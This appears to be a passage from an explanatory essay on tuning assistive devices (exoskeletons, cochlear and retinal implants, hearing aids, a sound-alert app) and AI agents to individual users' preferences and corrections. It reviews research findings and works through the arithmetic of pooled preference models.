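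Participants used 16.6% less energy walking with their chosen setting than with the motors providing no assistance. Schäfer and colleagues estimate the saving at 13.1% compared with not wearing the exoskeleton at all. But they didn't test a standard setting or another participant's setting, so the saving may have come from the assistance itself rather than the tuning. This explanation is more plausible because shifting any one timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to energy use. Participants may still have found their own timings more comfortable.

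The starting-point problem appeared here too. Everyone began with the same timings, and some people explored in only one direction from there. Schäfer and colleagues recommend random starting points for future studies of unguided tuning. They also asked participants how much they felt in control of their own walking, and the average score fell from 0.80 out of 1 without assistance to 0.49 with the setting people had chosen. Even when a search among assisted settings finds the one a person likes best, it can't show whether she would rather walk unaided.

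A search can also end with a worse setting than the one it started from. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* (2021), one prosthesis user ranked settings for comfort while an algorithm looked for a better one. At the end, the user preferred the starting setting. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to include the original setting in the final comparison.

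What a wearer wants may also depend on walking speed or load, just as a hearing aid user may want different gain at home and in a café. Starting again in each condition takes many more trials. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, let a Gaussian process share answers between similar conditions. The similarity between two settings now also depends on how close the conditions are:

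similarity = similarity of the settings × similarity of the conditions

In their simulations, conditions ran from 0 to 1 and the distance scale λ was 0.5. Two conditions 0.25 apart have a similarity of e^(−0.25² / (2 × 0.5²)) = 0.88, while conditions at opposite ends have a similarity of 0.14. An answer given at a slow walk therefore counts almost fully at a slightly faster pace but little at the fastest.

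The researchers tested the method on recorded answers from nine healthy adults. For an ankle device, preferences estimated from only five trials per condition correlated at 0.72 with those based on all of a person's answers, compared with 0.64 when each condition was learned separately. For an elbow device, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.53. Nobody tried the devices with the settings the method would have chosen, so it is unclear whether these modest gains would matter to a user.

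In the simulations, sharing made the estimates worse when preferences in neighbouring conditions were barely related. The woman's Saturday and Tuesday visits to the café are an extreme example, because they sound alike but call for opposite settings.

### When the user has to learn the setting

A cochlear implant converts sound into electrical pulses in the inner ear. Its frequency map assigns a range of pitches to each electrode, and users can take months to learn to understand speech through a map. In *Imaging-based frequency mapping for cochlear implants* (2023), 14 users tried a standard map and one based on images of their own inner ear. For three months they used whichever map was randomly selected each day, and for another three they chose freely. Twelve of the 14 kept the standard map.

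Word scores with the two maps did not differ significantly at the first fitting, but over the full three months they were higher with the standard map. An afternoon of paired comparisons would not have shown this difference. An algorithm for such a device would need to let users try each option for weeks, which leaves time for very few questions.

Another option is for a program to search for settings that improve performance instead of asking what users like. *Frequency Fitting Optimization Using Evolutionary Algorithm in Cochlear Implant Users* (2022) describes a program that generated 13 maps over three rounds, using word scores to decide which to combine and alter. The 27 participants recognised 41.7% of words in noise with their default map and 64.6% with the new one 45 to 60 days later. Ratings of sound quality also improved, and most participants kept the new map. Some of the improvement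 may have come from practice, because the scores were taken before and after the change. Word scores also gave the program a clear target, and there isn't one when the goal is to make a voice sound less tinny.

### Tuning simulated sight

A retinal implant stimulates cells at the back of the eye, producing spots of light whose size and shape differ from person to person. Each electrode needs settings for the strength, frequency and length of its pulses, which adds up to far too many values for someone to tune by comparison. In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem to 13 numbers that describe how one person perceives the spots. A neural network uses them to convert an image into pulses, so the tuning algorithm only has to learn those 13 numbers.

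Seventeen sighted students looked at simulations of what an implant user might see. In each comparison, they chose which of two images looked more like a given digit, such as "number eight". After 60 comparisons, 16 of the 17 preferred the tuned images both to those from the conventional method and to those from the same network with average numbers.

Earlier researchers had tested the method on simulated users, who tended to choose the image with the smaller pixel-by-pixel error. The students made the same choice as the simulated user only about half the time, no more often than chance. The tuned images also had a final error of 0.27, compared with 0.07 in the earlier simulations. People were evidently judging something other than pixel error, and still ended up with images they liked. Tests on simulated listeners alone may likewise not predict how a hearing aid algorithm will work with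 real ones.

The experiment was easier than tuning a real implant because a number beside each image gave its brightness, and the researchers told participants that 2 was ideal. Participants may have based some choices on the number instead of the image. A blind user would have no such number and would have to compare two patterns of light with her own idea of what an eight looks like.

### Corrections from users who can't hear the sound

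*UbiHearo* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that identifies sounds for deaf and hard-of-hearing people and suggests what to do. A car horn needs action if the user is crossing a street but not if she is sitting indoors. The app uses one small language model to work out whether she is indoors or outdoors and moving or still, and another to interpret the sound in that situation.

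The user can correct both the sound and the suggested action. The app does not retrain the main models on these corrections because one user provides only a few, mostly from the places where she spends her time, and a large model could fit them too closely. It might lose what it had learned from other people, overwrite earlier corrections or become less reliable about dangerous sounds. Training on the phone would also have to use little memory, and sending recordings elsewhere for training would reduce privacy.

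The researchers therefore freeze the main models and train a small add-on that adjusts the scores of possible answers:

final score = general model's score + α × personal correction

Here α sets the weight of the correction. Suppose a campus chime sounds and the general model scores "ignore" at 2 and "return to the classroom" at 0. A personal correction that adds 3 to the second score changes the advice. Training also penalises large departures from the general model and repeated changes to similar decisions. Verified alarms and sirens bypass the language models and trigger a fixed alert.

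Five people used the app for 21 days, and four of them taught it a personal sound.

| Sound | Recognised before correction | Recognised after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Campus chime | 0 of 22 | 23 of 23 |
| Television at home | 0 of 30 | 25 of 34 |
| Microwave | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cash register | 0 of 64 | 32 of 36 |

Overall, the app went from recognizing none of 119 occurrences of these sounds to recognizing 83 of 96 (86%). That is a large improvement from small corrections, but the counts don't show how often the adapted app reported one of these sounds when it wasn't there.

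The app's overall approval ratings, which range from 88.7% to 99.4%, are harder to trust because participants pressed "dislike" only when they noticed a mistake, and the researchers counted everything else as appropriate. As with hearing aids, a user who presses nothing isn't necessarily satisfied. A deaf user may also be unable to tell that the app missed a knock at the door, so another person or sensor has to check for those errors.

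### Asking first and being corrected later

An AI agent that shops or fetches things has another problem, because the user often sees only what it did and not what it could have done. The agent can ask before it acts, or learn from the user's correction afterwards. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in household tasks and online shopping. All the users were simulated. Language models played people with detailed lists of preferences, and in the shopping task fixed rules judged the purchases.

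The agents began with no information about a user. They learned over repeated tasks and were then tested without feedback. Next, the users' preferences changed, and the agents went through another round of learning and a second test.

| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
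| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from correction | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Asking the user before acting prevented many early mistakes. If a user asks for her favourite drink and the agent has no record of it, asking her what it is takes less trouble than bringing the wrong one. In theory, a question with four equally likely answers leaves a quarter of the possibilities, so two such questions leave about one in 16.

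Once the agent that could only ask before acting had written "likes Coke" in its memory, it stopped asking, so it kept bringing Coke after the user switched to Sprite. In the household task, it ended up doing worse than an agent with no memory. In the shopping task, it improved after the user's preferences changed but still finished 14 points behind the agent that used both kinds of feedback.

A correction works even when the agent is confident. Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests and changes her mind three times. If she corrects the first mistake after each change, and the agent fully understands her, it makes about three mistakes. Without corrections, it can keep making the same mistake until her preference changes back. The estimate of three mistakes assumes that she notices every error and objects, which many hearing aid users don't.

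The simulated users could also explain what they wanted. For example, the correction "I prefer tea when I am sleepy" gives the agent both the preference and the situation where it applies. The woman in the café can only tell her hearing aid that something is wrong. The experiment therefore supports combining questions with corrections, but it doesn't show how quickly an agent could learn a preference that the user can't put into words. Corrections also come too late for some actions, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

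### One reward for many people

The reward models that chatbot developers train on people's choices commonly use the same choice formula as the hearing aid algorithms. The main difference is that a hearing aid app can fit one model to one user, whereas standard chatbot training usually combines feedback from many people, as Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*. The resulting model reflects the average of preferences that may conflict.

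Suppose 60% of people prefer setting A and 40% prefer B, and each person picks their favourite nine times in ten. The share of choices for A is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

The Bradley–Terry formula converts 58% into a difference in value of ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32. For an individual who picks their favourite 90% of the time, the difference is 2.2. The pooled model therefore estimates a slight preference for A that nobody has. A system that maximises this reward will give everyone A, which is wrong for 40% of them. If the groups were equal in size, the pooled choices would look exactly like those of people with no preference.

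Collecting more answers would make the 58% more precise but wouldn't reveal the two groups. To find them, the developer needs to record who made each choice and ask the same people more than once. This matters most when the disagreement follows a pattern. If the people who prefer B mostly have severe hearing loss, the system will fail the same people every time. People who answer more questions also have more influence on the pooled reward, whether or not they are typical.

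Pooling works well where people agree. Nearly all listeners disliked losing 12 dB of bass, so an algorithm shouldn't need to be taught that by every new user. Xuan and colleagues used shared patterns only as a starting point, training an assistant on interactions with 1,000 simulated people and then adapting it to each real user with small adjustments on the device. This resembles a hearing aid prescription followed by fine-tuning. In a study, 34 people more often preferred the personalised responses and reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted, although familiarity with it could also have raised the later ratings.

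### Could a language model understand "tinny"?

A language model can easily learn that "tinny" usually means too much treble or too little bass. Like an audiologist, though, it can't tell from the word alone which of these the woman means. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer's figures for "sharp" or "tinny" were 70% for disliked increases in the middle and high bands and 28% for disliked low-band cuts. If both causes were equally likely beforehand, hearing one of these words raises the probability of too much treble to

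0.70 / (0.70 + 0.28) = 71%

A more capable model can't get more information from the word, but it can get it elsewhere. Suppose it offers her one version with less treble and another with more bass, and she picks the right one 80% of the time. If she picks less treble, the probability that this is the right remedy rises to about 91%. The model could also check her audiogram, the current gain and the type of eartip. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a hearing aid advisor of this kind, CAFA, in which several language-model agents combine the user's comments with her audiogram and live sound from her surroundings.

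Some of the best evidence on turning words into sound settings comes from music and audio equalisers. *One Prompt, Many Sounds* (2026) trained language models to predict a range of plausible settings for a request such as "make it clearer", because listeners mean different things by it. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses data from listeners who judged whether an equaliser setting satisfied a written request. A language model that had no special training and gave one fixed answer to each request received 14,087 approvals, more than either of two systems designed to reproduce the range of listeners' choices. Because these are counts, they rank the systems fairly only if listeners heard each one equally often.

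A single answer might do better because it can always match the most common meaning. If 60% of people mean one thing by a word and 40% mean another, always choosing the common meaning satisfies 60%, while choosing each meaning as often as people intend it satisfies only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Knowing the range of meanings is still useful, because the system can offer the second when the user rejects the first. However, the equaliser in these tests had only two controls, and a listener judging a recording doesn't have to follow a conversation through it.

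Hearing aid manufacturers already offer assistants that turn complaints into new settings. According to an article on AudiologyOnline, more than 150,000 people have used the Signia Assistant. The user chooses a type of problem, such as her own voice or sound quality, and machine learning helps select a solution. The article reports high satisfaction, but it is the manufacturer's account.

*TeleHear AI* describes a laboratory test of a generative AI assistant with 12 experienced hearing aid users. The users listened to recordings designed to cause common problems, described what they heard, and compared settings in an A/B test of the assistant's suggested changes. This comparison is a better test of the advice than asking whether it sounds sensible. Adding a decoy, a change suited to a different complaint, would make the test more informative.

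Language models may be more useful for asking about a complaint than for translating it. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI audiologist with 17 practising ones in 58 consultations with simulated patients. Blinded raters scored the AI higher in all 58, with an average of 4.30 out of 5 against 2.96 for the human audiologists. Its lead was largest in communication. The researchers had developed the AI using the same 21-item scoring list that the raters used, which probably helped it. Several of the researchers work for the company Orka Labs.

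The raters scored history-taking, communication and management, not the sound of a hearing aid. Simulated patients also answer from a written case, which the woman in the café doesn't have when asked how much bass she wants. But an AI that asks good questions could find out whether the problem is her friend's voice or her own, and whether it also occurs at home. It could also recognise when the gain shouldn't be changed. The system in *An Ontology-Based Expert System Approach for Hearing Aid Fitting* matches some complaints with cleaning the device or with therapy, and refers the user to a professional when a complaint gives too little information for an adjustment.
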